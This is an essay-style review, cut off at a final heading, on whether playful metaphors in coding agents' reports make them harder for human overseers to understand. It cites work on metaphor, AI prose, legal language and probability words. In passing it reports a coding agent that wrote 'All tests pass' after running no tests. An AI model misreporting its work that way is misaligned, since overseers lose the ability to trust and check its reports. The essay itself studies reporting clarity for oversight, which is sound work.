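Defenders argue that "bug", "fork" and "thread" were all fresh metaphors once, and that a rule against fresh metaphors would have kept them out of the language. *The Career of Metaphor*, by the psychologists Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner (2005), describes how a fresh metaphor becomes an established meaning of a word. Someone who hears "An obsession is a tumor" for the first time has to compare the two things and find a pattern of relations that they share. If the same person then hears that doubt is a tumor and that a grudge is a tumor, and finds the same pattern each time, the pattern becomes attached to the word. "Tumor" then has a second, more abstract meaning, and the listener can place the next example in that category without making the comparison again. "Roadblock" and "blueprint" have already acquired such meanings.

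Bowdle and Gentner give two conditions for a metaphor to get that far. First, the comparison has to suggest a coherent category, which is more likely when it rests on connected relations than on a few isolated traits. "The sun is a tangerine" picks out roundness and orangeness, and people don't need a word for things that share those two traits. Second, the language must not already have a word for the category. An encyclopedia could be called a silver mine, but "gold mine" already has that meaning.

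"Gremlin" does badly on both conditions. It can stand for almost any fault, so readers can't settle on one pattern. Even if they settled on "fault in a program", "bug" already means that. "Load-bearing" does much better because it describes a relation that "important" doesn't express, in which removing one thing makes another fail.

Jadhav complains that Claude calls almost everything "load-bearing". On Bowdle and Gentner's account, a metaphor becomes conventional by being applied to a wide range of things, provided that its meaning stays the same. Jadhav's complaint is therefore right if Claude uses the word as general praise, rather than for paragraphs that the rest of the argument depends on.

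Psychologists dispute whether familiarity is what makes a metaphor easy to understand. *Roosters, Robins, and Alarm Clocks* (2006) compares it with aptness, or how well the comparison fits, which other researchers had proposed as the better explanation. If aptness matters more, readers may understand a well-chosen metaphor quickly the first time they see it, while a poor one may stay awkward even after a hundred pull requests. "Load-bearing" would then be easier to defend than "goblins", because it fits better.

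A bolder defense is that some metaphors have no literal equivalent. Boyd argued this about certain scientific metaphors, calling them theory-constitutive and distinguishing them from literary ones. Scientists sometimes need to name something before they can describe it, and a metaphor can supply the name while the research continues. Comparing the mind to a computer, for example, helped psychologists develop their theory by suggesting what to look for, such as separate stages of processing.

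An agent looking for a fault is sometimes in a similar position. If a cache occasionally returns old prices and nobody knows why, the agent can call the unknown cause "the gremlin". It can then report that the gremlin appears only after a restart, and later that the gremlin turned out to be two programs writing under the same key.

*Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey, 1992) builds on Boyd's idea and shows the trouble with this defense. Cummiskey asks how a scientific term can fail to refer to anything, as happened with "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. If a term referred to whatever prompted people to use it, it could never fail, because something always prompts its use, and "phlogiston" would refer to oxygen. Cummiskey answers that the metaphor limits what the term can refer to, so the term refers only if researchers eventually find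 something roughly like what the metaphor implies.

"Leak" passes this test. A programmer who reports a memory leak implies that the program keeps taking memory without releasing it, and an investigation can show that it doesn't. "Gremlin" implies only mischief, so any fault that turns up will count as the gremlin, and nobody can find out that there wasn't one. The agent could have written "the unknown cause of the old prices", which is literal, works just as well as a name, and makes it clear that the cause is unknown. Boyd's argument supports metaphors that commit the writer to a specific claim, and the playful ones mostly don't.

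A figure of speech can be very exact when the writer takes care with it. *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science* (Gentner and Jeziorski, 1993) describes how the French physicist Sadi Carnot compared heat passing through an engine with water going over a waterfall. Carnot matched the height of the fall with the temperature difference, and the quantity of water with the quantity of heat. A waterfall's power is proportional to its height, so Carnot asked whether the power from heat was likewise proportional to the temperature difference, and wrote that this was not yet known. Readers could therefore tell his claims from his guesses, which they can't do with many literal reports.

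One principle that Gentner and Jeziorski find in such careful analogies is that each thing on one side should match only one thing on the other. The playful billing report breaks this rule even in its complete version. The gremlin gnaws on the requests, the agent evicts the gremlin, and then the function gets five bites. The eater is first the fault and then the repaired code, so the reader has to stop and work out what "it" is.

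### Whether personification compresses without loss

Defenders have a separate argument for personification, as in the files that "argue" and the tests that "vouch". The user who collected those lines suggests that it is a kind of compression. The model takes a relation between two things, such as "*a* is evidence about *b*", and replaces it with something a person in that position would do, such as vouching. The sentence gets shorter and, if all goes well, still conveys the relation.

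A playful metaphor works only if the reader can recover the relation it replaced. When a writer replaces the original relation *R*(*a*, *b*) with *V*(*a*, *b*), a version with a lively verb, the reader can recover *R* from *V* only if no other relation that makes sense in the context would also have produced *V*.

One of the collected lines uses "vouches for" in two senses. It first describes a green test suite that vouches for the paths it took, then adds that "a suite that has bitten you vouches for its teeth". The collector explains the second half as meaning that tests which have caught real bugs have shown that they can detect bugs. The tests are therefore evidence about the program in the first half, while in the second their record is evidence about the tests themselves. Readers can separate the two senses because "paths" and "teeth" are so different. In "the suite vouches for it",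 the word "it" doesn't show which sense is meant, and the claim could even be that the tests have caught this sort of fault before.

Defenders of playful metaphor can fairly answer that plain verbs have the same problem. "The change is tested" is literal, but it leaves open whether the agent ran the tests or only wrote them. Any summary loses information when its verb covers too many cases. But a programmer who reads "tested" knows roughly what it could mean, whereas "vouches" adds possibilities that nobody has listed.

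The collector also expects a long run of such sentences to be harder for people to follow than for a capable model. This limits the argument considerably, because an overseer is often a person.

The remaining defense is that readers can learn the style. Deng, interviewed by the University of Waterloo, argues that doing so is practical because someone who knows the style can understand an agent's compressed output at once, instead of repeatedly asking for a simpler version. People learn any technical vocabulary this way, and newcomers to medicine or law face much harder vocabulary.

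But Deng also calls the style surprisingly difficult for people who haven't spent much time with coding agents, and built a translator for them. According to the announcement of the university's interview, the translator had over a million views on X, so there is evidently some demand. Learning the vocabulary is also worthwhile only if it lasts. Borrowed technical terms meet that condition: "byte-identical" had a fixed meaning before Claude used it and will keep it. There is little reason to study creature metaphors, since a company can create the habit by accident in one model and remove it from the next.

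### The case that wording is a distraction

Skeptics would compare the playful billing report that has every fact the overseer needs with the real report that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked, in which an agent wrote "All tests pass" after running no tests. An overseer who chose the plainer report for its style would choose the false one.

The skeptics' first premise is that overseers are harmed when they believe something false or fail to learn something important. Grice would have had some sympathy with this, since he remarked that people judge a long-winded speaker more mildly than one who says something the speaker believes to be false. Critics object that the premise leaves out the reader's time and attention. An overseer who spends a minute decoding each of forty reports has less patience for the next one, and may stop reading before the sentence that matters. Skeptics can accept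 this and still doubt that it is as serious as putting a broken billing program into use.

Their second premise is that wording and truth vary independently. Gentner and Jeziorski make the same distinction for scientific analogies. Their principles concern whether an analogy is coherent, and the truth of its conclusions has to be checked separately. For example, Carnot's waterfall analogy was careful and productive, even though it matched the water with caloric, a nonexistent weightless fluid that scientists then believed heat to be.

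Wording and truth may still be related in practice. An agent that can write "gremlin" can easily finish a sentence without naming the fault, and the sentence will still look complete. Critics therefore suspect that playful reports leave out more. Skeptics point to the billing report, which is plainly worded but leaves out just as much. A model that stopped using playful metaphors might just write more reports like that one.

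Critics' better objection is that an overseer can catch a literal falsehood. "All tests pass" was specific enough for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich to compare it with a log and show that it had no support. An overseer can't use a log to refute a report of a gremlin. On this view, clear wording matters most when the report is false, because it gives the overseer a claim to refute.

This objection seems right, but it assumes that somebody looks at the log. If nobody does, the clear falsehood is more dangerous, because readers believe it and move on, while the word "gremlin" might have led them to ask a question. The strength of the objection depends on what reviewers do with the reports they get.

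The skeptics' last premise, that effort spent on wording takes away from checking, is their weakest. A line in a prompt takes almost no effort to write, and OpenAI could write its rule about goblins without giving up any work on accuracy. Rules about wording do carry a subtler risk. An agent told to keep things simple may turn five passes and one named failure into "most tests passed", and a company that sees fewer complaints about style may conclude that its agents' reports have improved.

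### Four questions that divide them

Better definitions won't settle the rest of the disagreement, which turns on four questions of fact.

1. **How much harder is a playful report to understand when it contains the same facts as a literal one?** Critics expect a real cost. Defenders expect one that fades as readers become familiar with the words, or that never appears if the metaphor is apt. Skeptics can allow for a small cost, but a large one would damage their case.

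2. **Does playful wording change how sure the agent seems to be?** "Evicted" sounds final, and a witness who vouches sounds certain. But a joke may also make a reader take the whole report less seriously. If readers come away with the same degree of confidence either way, critics lose one of their main reasons for treating metaphor as worse than ordinary vagueness.

3. **How much harm do false and missing statements do, compared with wording?** Skeptics need this harm to be much the larger of the two. They also need it to be about as common in plain reports as in playful ones, because if agents leave out more when they are being playful, wording is part of the problem after all.

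4. **Do reviewers check reports against the diff or the log?** If they usually do, a checkable sentence is valuable even when it is false, and critics have a strong reason to insist on literal wording. If they rarely do, replacing "the suite vouches for it" with "all tests pass" may only make an untested change easier to approve.

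## Does figurative wording make technical text harder to understand?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing how well overseers understand the same agent report in playful and literal wording. But linguists have counted hard constructions in what coding agents write, and psychologists have timed people reading metaphors and tested people on rewritten contracts. This research suggests that fresh metaphors slow readers slightly, and that rare words and tangled sentences are a greater concern.

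### Hard constructions in the writing of 14 models

Clark and colleagues asked whether recent AI prose is full of constructions that slow readers down. They collected text from 14 models. Nine were leading or nearly leading models: GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, four models from Anthropic and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The other five were small open models, versions of Llama and Olmo at different stages of training.

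Twelve of the models each held ten casual conversations, on subjects such as learning the guitar at 40. The nine leading models each worked on five public code projects, and all 14 wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments. The researchers analyzed only the last message of each turn in the coding sessions, which an overseer is most likely to read. They replaced file names and code with a placeholder so that an odd function name could not make a sentence look hard to read.

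Software then measured these features:

| Feature | Example from a model | Why it should be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences (two measures) | "verified red against the original" | People read unpredictable words more slowly. |
| Long gaps between related words | "Has the building had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims?" | The reader has to remember "had" until "claims" arrives. |
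| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, with no word to mark the clause. |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which noun describes which. |
| Noun turned into a verb | "calendar it" | The reader first takes the word for a noun. |
| Thing doing what living beings do | "this asymmetry bites" | The subject doesn't suit the verb. |

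Clark and colleagues compared the models' writing with roughly similar human text. They compared the conversations with film and television subtitles, the coding replies with posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the essays with 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students in grades 6 to 12.

Another test compared the models' sentences with reworded versions of them. A translation program turned each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps most of the content but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. For example, "where this asymmetry bites" might become "where this asymmetry causes problems". If a construction is rarer after translation, the model could have expressed the same thing in a more ordinary way.

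By this test, nearly all the leading models overused rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, things described as if they were alive, and relative clauses without "that". They used fewer clauses with "that" than their translations did, so they apparently tend to leave out optional words. The differences were smaller in the essays. Clark and colleagues speculate that these habits become stronger in long exchanges, which would make the problem worse for people who work with a coding agent for hours.

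Translation alone can't explain why some models' prose changed more than others'. Among the small models, the same translator made little change to text from the Llama models and the least-trained version of Olmo. Within the Olmo family, the change was larger for the model trained to follow instructions than for the basic model, and larger still for the one trained to reason at length. These differences only partly answer the objection that translation makes all prose plainer, even a good novelist's.

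All nine leading models used more rare sequences than human writers did, and more often described things as acting like living beings. In conversation, most of them also put related words further apart, stacked more nouns and left "that" out of more clauses. Film dialogue is a demanding standard on those points because screenwriters mean it to be understood on first hearing.

Clark and colleagues measured the text of these replies and inferred its difficulty from earlier research on reading. No one read the replies for the study, so we can't tell from the results how often an overseer would have misunderstood an agent, or how much time anyone would have lost.

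### Things that bite, promise and swallow

The last feature in the table is the closest to playful metaphor. To count it, one program found active verbs whose subject was an inanimate noun, a word such as "it" or "this", or a piece of code. A second program then classified each verb by whether it normally needs a living subject.

The sentences that passed are varied. They include functions that "swallow" errors, docstrings that "promise" things, and an essay's remark that an objection "misunderstands" how community service works. That remark is easy to follow. But GPT-5.6 Sol told one user that "sometimes chaos has a 1099", and a reader can't understand the joke without knowing that a 1099 is an American tax form. We can therefore learn little from the count about how much of this personification confuses readers.

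Clark and colleagues think models may favor such verbs because they are short. For instance, "bites" replaces "causes an issue". The short verb is enough if the reader only needs to know that there is a problem. But an overseer would usually want the extra information in a longer sentence such as "this asymmetry makes the solver reject valid puzzles".

The comparison with people is also weaker here than it looks. The researchers counted this feature in human writing only for the student essays, so their finding that all nine leading models use it more than people do is based on American schoolchildren writing about topics like a school's cell phone policy. Programmers have long written that a parser "chokes" on a tab, and they might use such wording as often as Claude does. The researchers didn't count it in the Stack Exchange posts, so coding replies can be compared only with the models'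 own translated sentences.

The study's clearest good news is about Claude Opus 5.5, which had lower figures than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in three settings). In eight comparisons, the two models' 95% intervals did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for those differences. The coding figures come from only five sessions per model, which makes small differences hard to establish. Still, the drop fits Kernion's view that Anthropic found a better balance in Opus 5.5, and it suggests that a company can make a model more capable without making its prose harder. Nobody has tested whether people understand Opus 5.5 better than Opus 5.

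### What a price on length does to a small model

Clark and colleagues suspect that the dropped words come from training that rewards correct answers and discourages long ones, with no human reader involved. They couldn't retrain Claude to test this, so they used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. It had to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Most descriptions had two correct wordings, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote", which differ by one token (a word or part of a word).

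The reward for each sentence was:

reward = correctness − λ × number of tokens

Correctness was 1 if a sentence was correct and properly formed and 0 otherwise, and λ set the penalty for each token. In half of the 24 training runs, the researchers also penalized the model for departing from its original behavior, and β set the strength of that penalty.

Suppose the short wording saves Δ tokens. In theory, training with both penalties multiplies the odds of the short wording by *e* raised to the power λΔ/β. With β at 0.04 and λ at 0.1, the largest per-token penalty tried, saving one token multiplies the odds by *e* to the power 2.5, or about 12. A model that began by using each wording half the time would end up using the short one 92% of the time. With the smallest per-token penalty, 0.01, it would use the short one only 56% of the time. If β is zero, the preference can keep growing for as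 long as training lasts.

The results went in the same direction. In runs with β at zero, any penalty on length made the model drop an optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on. With the second penalty in place, the preference for short wordings grew more slowly. People tend to keep "that" when the words after it are harder to predict, so a model that always drops it leaves it out where it would help the reader.

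The model also began to leave out "that" in constructions it had not been trained on, such as "was sure the door was locked", but the habit did not spread much further. Clark and colleagues tested four unrelated pairs of wordings and found a shift in only one, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only when β was zero. The model did not become more likely to shorten "in order to catch the train". It already tended to use "all the cookies" rather than "all of the cookies", which left almost no room for change. It also did not shift from "it was hit by a falling branch" toward "a falling branch hit it", although that pair is the closest of the four to personification, because the shorter version makes a thing the subject.

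A length penalty can produce clipped prose. The experiment is no evidence that it also produces goblin metaphors, because none of the pairs offered the model a choice between a figure of speech and a literal phrase. A side result may be more relevant. With no length penalty and β at zero, the model ended up always using the short wording in some runs and never using it in others, so training can apparently establish a habit that nobody rewarded.

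### Where real users got lost

When people don't understand a chatbot, they ask for the same thing again or write that the answer makes no sense. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, looked for both signs in about 43,100 conversations on finance and 41,500 on health, which American users of ChatGPT and Gemini had agreed to share for pay.

A program flagged a user's message as a repeated request if it closely resembled an earlier one. A trained classifier picked out messages in which the user was confused by the previous answer rather than by the subject. The researchers then measured five properties of the answers that came before these messages: length, reading ease (a standard score based on the length of words and sentences), amount of formatting, variety of vocabulary, and density (the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives per function word). The invented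 Claudish sentence "Suite green, live path untouched", for example, contains no function words.

The odds that people would ask for clarification were about 2.6 times as high when they wanted to learn about a financial subject as in other finance conversations, allowing for the other factors. The odds were about a quarter lower when they wanted to look up a simple fact. An overseer who has to understand an unfamiliar repair is presumably more like the learner.

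Answers with easier reading scores were not associated with fewer repeated requests, and in the simpler analyses they were associated with slightly more requests for clarification. Longer answers were associated with fewer repeated requests. So were answers with more varied vocabulary, but mainly when they were short, and the advantage disappeared at around 600 words. This pattern appeared in both finance and health.

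In the finance conversations, longer answers went with less confusion when the prose was loose and more when it was dense. Dense answers were associated with more confusion than loose ones only above about 150 to 200 words, though the researchers warn against treating that as a general limit. The health conversations did not show the same pattern, so the finding is weak evidence for the common belief that dense prose confuses people. Wang and colleagues propose that readers have a "complexity budget" and can cope with one kind of difficulty as long as there isn't too much of another. That is plausible, and it would mean that a playful metaphor such as "gremlin" does less harm in a plain sentence than in a dense one. They acknowledge that their data don't measure such a budget directly.

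These conversations can't show whether metaphor makes technical text harder to understand. None of the five measures distinguishes "gremlin" from any other noun, and a report full of such metaphors might score well for varied vocabulary. The users wrote between July and October 2025, before OpenAI noticed the goblin metaphors. They also chose their own chatbots and questions, so differences between the answers may reflect differences between the users.

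Another limitation, which matters even more for overseers, is that a user who misunderstands an answer without noticing has no reason to ask about it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Natalie Friedman and others that did test for unnoticed errors, by varying the length of AI explanations. When the AI's reasoning was wrong, people spotted the mistake more accurately after reading a medium-length explanation than a shorter or longer one.

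### Fresh metaphors slow people down slightly

Eye tracking comes closer to measuring the effect of a single figure of speech. Columbus, Sheikh and colleagues (2015), in *Individual differences in executive control relate to metaphor processing*, recorded the eye movements of fewer than 40 native English speakers as they read sentences such as "The textbooks snored on the desk at the end of the day". For comparison, other readers saw a literal sentence about a sailor snoring in a hammock. The study timed people as they read the kind of figure that Clark and colleagues counted.

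Readers looked about 8% longer at the verb when its metaphorical use was unfamiliar, a difference of some 20 milliseconds on a verb that took about 270. When the metaphorical use was as familiar as the literal one, as in "The model flitted between hair colors", there was no reliable difference.

A hint earlier in the sentence, such as "unopened" in "The unopened textbooks snored", helped some readers. Those who had done well on a separate test of suppressing habitual responses read the sentence about as fast as the literal version. Those who had done badly were slower and more likely to reread "unopened". The evidence for this difference is borderline, so it may not hold up.

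A few hundredths of a second hardly matter to a developer, even in a report with a dozen such verbs. But the sentences in this experiment were easy to interpret. Textbooks that "snore" on a desk are lying there unused, and the rest of the sentence leaves few other possibilities. A developer who reads "a gremlin in the cache" can't tell from the phrase which fault is meant. The experiment therefore measures only the delay when readers can work out a metaphor, which is probably a smaller problem than being unable to work it out.

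The same readers spent less total time on familiar idioms, such as "bit her lip" in the sense of keeping quiet, than on matched literal phrases. Gibbs (1980), in *Spilling the beans on understanding and memory for idioms in conversation*, similarly found that people in a conversation understand a familiar idiom faster than a literal use of the same words. So figurative language isn't inherently slow to understand, and unfamiliarity is the more likely cause of delays. This also fits Bowdle and Gentner's account of how a repeated metaphor becomes an ordinary meaning.

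### Why the writer may not notice

Familiarity with an expression also affects how clear people expect it to be to others. In *Intuitions of the transparency of idioms* (1995), Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly taught people old expressions that hardly anyone uses now, such as "the goose hangs high". Some learned from a story that it means things look good, and others learned the opposite. Afterwards, people tended to think that the meaning they had learned suited the words and to expect a stranger to arrive at it too, so at least one group was wrong about the stranger.

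This matters when a report is passed to someone who wasn't involved in the work. Suppose a developer spends an afternoon with an agent that calls out-of-date cache entries "gremlins", and by the end the word seems obvious. The developer approves a pull request titled "Evict cache gremlins", and a colleague who wasn't there thinks it means that two programs were writing to the cache at once. Neither of them sees a reason to ask. The developer is a poor judge of whether the title is clear because they already know what it means.

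The experiment tested idioms, which differ from creature metaphors, and its participants were not reading about software. But the result weakens one defense of playful reports, that people who use coding agents say they understand them, because some of those users learned what the metaphors meant during the session.

### Metaphors that teach

Metaphor has also helped people learn technical subjects, including programming. In the 1970s, the psychologist Richard Mayer taught beginners a simple programming language and gave some of them a concrete model of the computer, in which memory was an erasable scoreboard and input arrived at a ticket window. Those learners did better on problems that went beyond what the text had covered, but not on simple problems that closely resembled it.

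In a 1983 study, Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner compared students who pictured electric current as flowing water with students who pictured it as a crowd passing through gates. Those who pictured water reasoned better about combinations of batteries, while those who pictured a crowd reasoned better about resistors. A metaphor that helps with one part of a subject may be little help with another.

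Defenders of lively reports can fairly cite these experiments, but the metaphors in them explained how a computer works, which a word like "gremlin" doesn't. Each part of the scoreboard stood for a specific part of the computer, and writing a new number on it erased the old one, just as storing a new value replaces the previous value. The learners also had time to get used to the comparison and kept using it, whereas an overseer reads most reports once, to find out what happened on a particular occasion.

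A metaphor could help when someone asks an agent how retry limits work. "Waiting longer after each failed call, as you would with a busy phone line" helps a newcomer see why the waits get longer. A report on the repair would still need to give the number of attempts.

### Lawyers have a similar problem

The best evidence on which features of technical prose make it harder to understand comes from contracts. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) kept the content of contracts the same and changed the prose. This tested the argument, made by legal theorists, that contracts are hard to read because their concepts are difficult. One might similarly argue that a work report is hard to read because software is difficult.

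They first analyzed about ten million words and found that contracts contain far more rare jargon, passive verbs, odd capitals and center-embedded clauses than nine other kinds of English. A center-embedded clause separates parts of a sentence that belong together. In one example, a contract refers to any payment that "would be subject to excise tax", but a 22-word parenthesis separates the payment from "would" to define a term the reader doesn't need yet. The rewritten version moves the definition into its own sentence.

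In two experiments with a total of 184 people, readers remembered and understood less of passages with center-embedding (one clause placed inside another), rare words, passive verbs and odd capitals than of versions without them. Center-embedding reduced recall the most. Replacing rare words, such as "lessee" with "tenant", also helped, according to MIT News' *Objection*, while passive verbs and odd capitals made no measurable difference to understanding. An earlier experiment, *What did I sign?*, also found that center-embedding hurt recall more than the passive voice did.

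Simpler wording also helped experienced readers. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* describes a later study of 105 American lawyers. They scored 45% on recall of traditional contracts, Gizmodo reports, compared with 38% for nonlawyers in the earlier research. With simplified versions, the lawyers scored above 50%. The simpler wording therefore improved their recall nearly as much as their training and practice seem to have done.

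That complicates Deng's advice to learn Claudish. Someone who learns the vocabulary will probably understand agents' reports better, as lawyers understand contracts better. But the lawyers still had to remember the beginning of each interrupted sentence until they reached the end, and knowing what "lessee" means doesn't make that easier. The Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, makes the same distinction about AI prose: exposure may make it more familiar, but working memory limits how much density a person can handle.

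The legal studies provide no direct evidence about metaphor, because contracts contain little playful language. Their passages were also long and unappealing to most readers, while an agent's report may be four sentences long. But the missing experiment on metaphor could use their method of changing one thing about the prose at a time.

### The same two facts, made harder in four ways

The billing repair shows how different these changes are. A plain report of two facts from it would read, "`fetch_invoice` now stops after five attempts and raises `InvoiceTimeout`. I have not checked whether `nightly_sync.py` handles that error."

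| What changed | The report | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| A playful verb | "`fetch_invoice` now goes to bed after five attempts and raises `InvoiceTimeout`. I have not checked whether `nightly_sync.py` handles that error." | Columbus and colleagues found slightly slower reading when such a verb is unfamiliar. |
| Density | "`fetch_invoice` five-attempt-capped, then `InvoiceTimeout`; `nightly_sync.py` handling unchecked." | Wang and colleagues linked density to confusion in long answers about finance, but not about health. |
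| Rare words | "`fetch_invoice` now desists after five attempts and raises `InvoiceTimeout`. I have not ascertained whether `nightly_sync.py` handles that error." | Common words improved recall and understanding of contracts, according to MIT News. |
| Sentence structure | "The error that `fetch_invoice`, which now stops after five attempts, raises, `InvoiceTimeout`, may not be one that `nightly_sync.py`, which I have not checked, handles." | Martínez and colleagues found that interrupted sentences harmed recall the most. |

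The playful version is the second clearest of the five. The last one contains no figure of speech that a programmer would notice, yet most readers will need to read it twice. If an agent's report is hard to follow, readers may complain about the metaphor first simply because it is the easiest thing to point to.

Real Claudish often combines several of these difficulties. "Where this asymmetry bites" has a playful verb, while "attempt-gated at five, then raises" has rare wording and missing words. A study that found such reports hard to understand would not show which difficulty was responsible, and removing only the playful verbs might help less than expected.

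The nearest existing experiment with people is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which participants read articles with or without language that describes AI as though it were human. The researchers were studying opinions, so they excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine reading questions correctly. The main sample therefore can't be used to study comprehension, but the number of people who passed is a rough measure of it. Of 200 people who read the humanlike article about language models, 175 passed, compared with 162 of 200 who read the other version. For a second pair of articles, the numbers were 191 and 190.

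These results show no sign that humanlike wording made the articles harder to understand. In the first comparison, readers of the humanlike wording did better, though chance could explain the difference. People may also have failed because they weren't paying attention. And reading an article for the general public is a different task from finding an untested change in a billing program.

An experiment on work reports would need programmers, a real repair, and versions of the report like those in the table, plus a few that combine two difficulties. After reading, the programmers would have to say from memory what the agent changed and what it left unchecked. They would also need to say how sure they were of each answer, because a reader who is certain of the wrong fault won't open the diff.

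## Does figurative wording hide how sure the agent is?

A reader can understand every word of a report and still trust it too much or too little. If an agent writes "The suite vouches for it", one overseer may be almost certain that the repair works and another only hopeful, and neither can tell from the phrase how confident the agent had reason to be.

### What calibrated reporting requires

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. If it makes 100 claims, each with 90% confidence, about 90 should be true. If only 70 are, the agent is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

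Agents are surer of some claims than of others, so researchers group claims by confidence, measure the gap in each group and take a weighted average. Say the same agent makes another 50 claims with 60% confidence, and 30 of them are true. That group has no gap, and the average error is:

(100 × 20 + 50 × 0) ÷ 150 ≈ 13 percentage points

For a report to be useful, the agent's confidence has to be higher for true claims than for false ones, as well as being calibrated on average. An agent that is right 80% of the time could attach "80% sure" to every claim and be perfectly calibrated, but the overseer wouldn't know which claims to check first.

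Few work reports contain percentages, so overseers have to judge confidence from the wording. A developer who reads enough of an agent's reports might learn that the agent is right about seven times in ten when it writes "probably". The developer can't learn how reliable a metaphor is in the same way if the agent invents it for one bug, because they may never see it again.

Overseers need to know how likely a claim is, how serious the consequences could be, and what evidence the agent has. In the invented billing repair, the agent had not checked whether `nightly_sync.py` handles a new error. The owner would want to know how likely the program is to fail, and whether a failure would mean an untidy log or a day without invoices. The evidence matters because an agent that has read the whole program and one that has seen only its file name might both put the chance of failure at 60%, but a minute's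 reading could completely change the second agent's estimate.

### An effect "hanging by a thread"

Suppose an online shop asks an analysis agent whether a new checkout page makes customers spend more. The agent estimates that the page adds $1.80 to the average order, with a 95% interval from −$0.10 to $3.70. It writes in its report, "The effect is hanging by a thread."

A 95% interval is a calibrated claim, because about 95 of every 100 properly computed intervals should contain the true value. This one extends $1.90 on either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about $0.97. The estimate is 1.86 standard errors above zero, just short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. If the page made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero in about 6% of such studies.

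Someone who sees only the metaphor could take it in several ways:

| Possible reading | Do the numbers support it? | What the shop might do |
|---|---|---|
| The result is only just statistically significant. | No, the interval includes zero. | Launch the page |
| The result just misses significance. | Yes | Collect more data |
| The estimate is imprecise. | Yes, the true effect could plausibly be nothing or twice the estimate. | Collect more data |
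| The effect is too small to matter. | That depends on the shop's costs. | Drop the page |
| A few large orders account for the effect. | They can't settle it. | Look at those orders |
| The effect disappears if the agent analyzes the data differently. | They can't settle it. | Try other analyses |
| The effect is fading from week to week. | They can't settle it. | Plot it over time |

The result is not significant, but a manager could easily take "hangs by a thread" to mean that it only just is, since something that hangs by a thread has not fallen yet. The manager might then launch a page that has no effect.

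Defenders could answer that many managers can't interpret an interval, and that the metaphor at least prompts them to be careful. "Borderline" would do that too, with fewer possible meanings, although it also doesn't show which side of the threshold the result is on. A better report would give the estimate and the interval, then add, "I can't rule out that the page has no effect, and I haven't checked whether a few large orders account for the increase." Adding "it's hanging by a thread" after that does little harm, because the reader already knows what is uncertain.

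### A "little gremlin" that deletes invoices

A metaphor can also change how serious a problem sounds without changing the stated probability. Suppose the billing program deletes an invoice when two people save it at almost the same moment, and there is no backup. The agent finds this in 3 of 1,000 simulated saves and reports "a little gremlin that eats about 3 in 1,000 saved invoices".

The rate is exactly right. If the business saves 20,000 invoices a day and the simulation is realistic, the program will destroy about 60 of them each day. But "little" could describe the amount of code at fault, the rate or the damage, and a reader might think that an invoice eaten by a gremlin could reappear when someone reloads the page. A manager with 20 bugs to prioritize could easily leave this one until next week, but would be less likely to do so if told that the program "permanently deletes" invoices.

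The severity of an outcome can also affect how likely readers think it is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, describes experiments in which people took the same probability word to mean a higher chance when the outcome was more severe, even when researchers held the actual frequency constant. So if the agent had written that the gremlin "might" eat an invoice, making the damage sound minor could have made it sound less likely. However, the experiments compared different outcomes, not serious and playful descriptions of the same one. An exact rate, such as 3 in 1,000, leaves readers less room to make this adjustment.

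### Ordinary words for probability

Replacing a metaphor with "likely" or "possible" still leaves readers unsure how confident the agent is, because people interpret those words very differently too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that interpretations of "possible" range from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, tried to fix this by defining "likely" in its reports as a probability above 66%, "very likely" as above 90% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of these definitions that drew almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. People read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability the writers intended. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the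 definitions, so they took "very likely" to mean less likely than the scientists intended and "very unlikely" to mean more likely.

These readers had the panel's table of definitions. A second group saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary of the study, 27% of people interpreted the words as the panel intended. This rose to 40% when the sentences included the numbers, so most readers still misinterpreted them.

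Readers' opinions account for some of the variation. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found that interpretations varied with people's ideology and their views on climate change, but the benefit of adding numbers didn't vary with either. A developer who is eager to finish for the day might similarly read more confidence into "should be fine now" than the agent had grounds for, though participants in these studies weren't reading about code.

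The wording of a probability can also affect how strong readers think the evidence is. The IPCC prefers "unlikely" to "a small probability" for outcomes that probably won't happen. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, argue that negative terms like "unlikely" may lead readers to doubt the evidence and to think that scientists disagree. An agent that writes "data loss is unlikely" may therefore seem to have weaker grounds than one that writes "there is a small chance of data loss", even if both ran the same tests.

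All of this research concerns ordinary probability words, so it bears only indirectly on playful metaphor. Still, it suggests how hard it is to tell from a metaphor how sure an agent is. "Likely" has a dictionary meaning and a number assigned by the IPCC, but nobody has defined what probability "hanging by a thread" conveys.

### Readers who miss the joke

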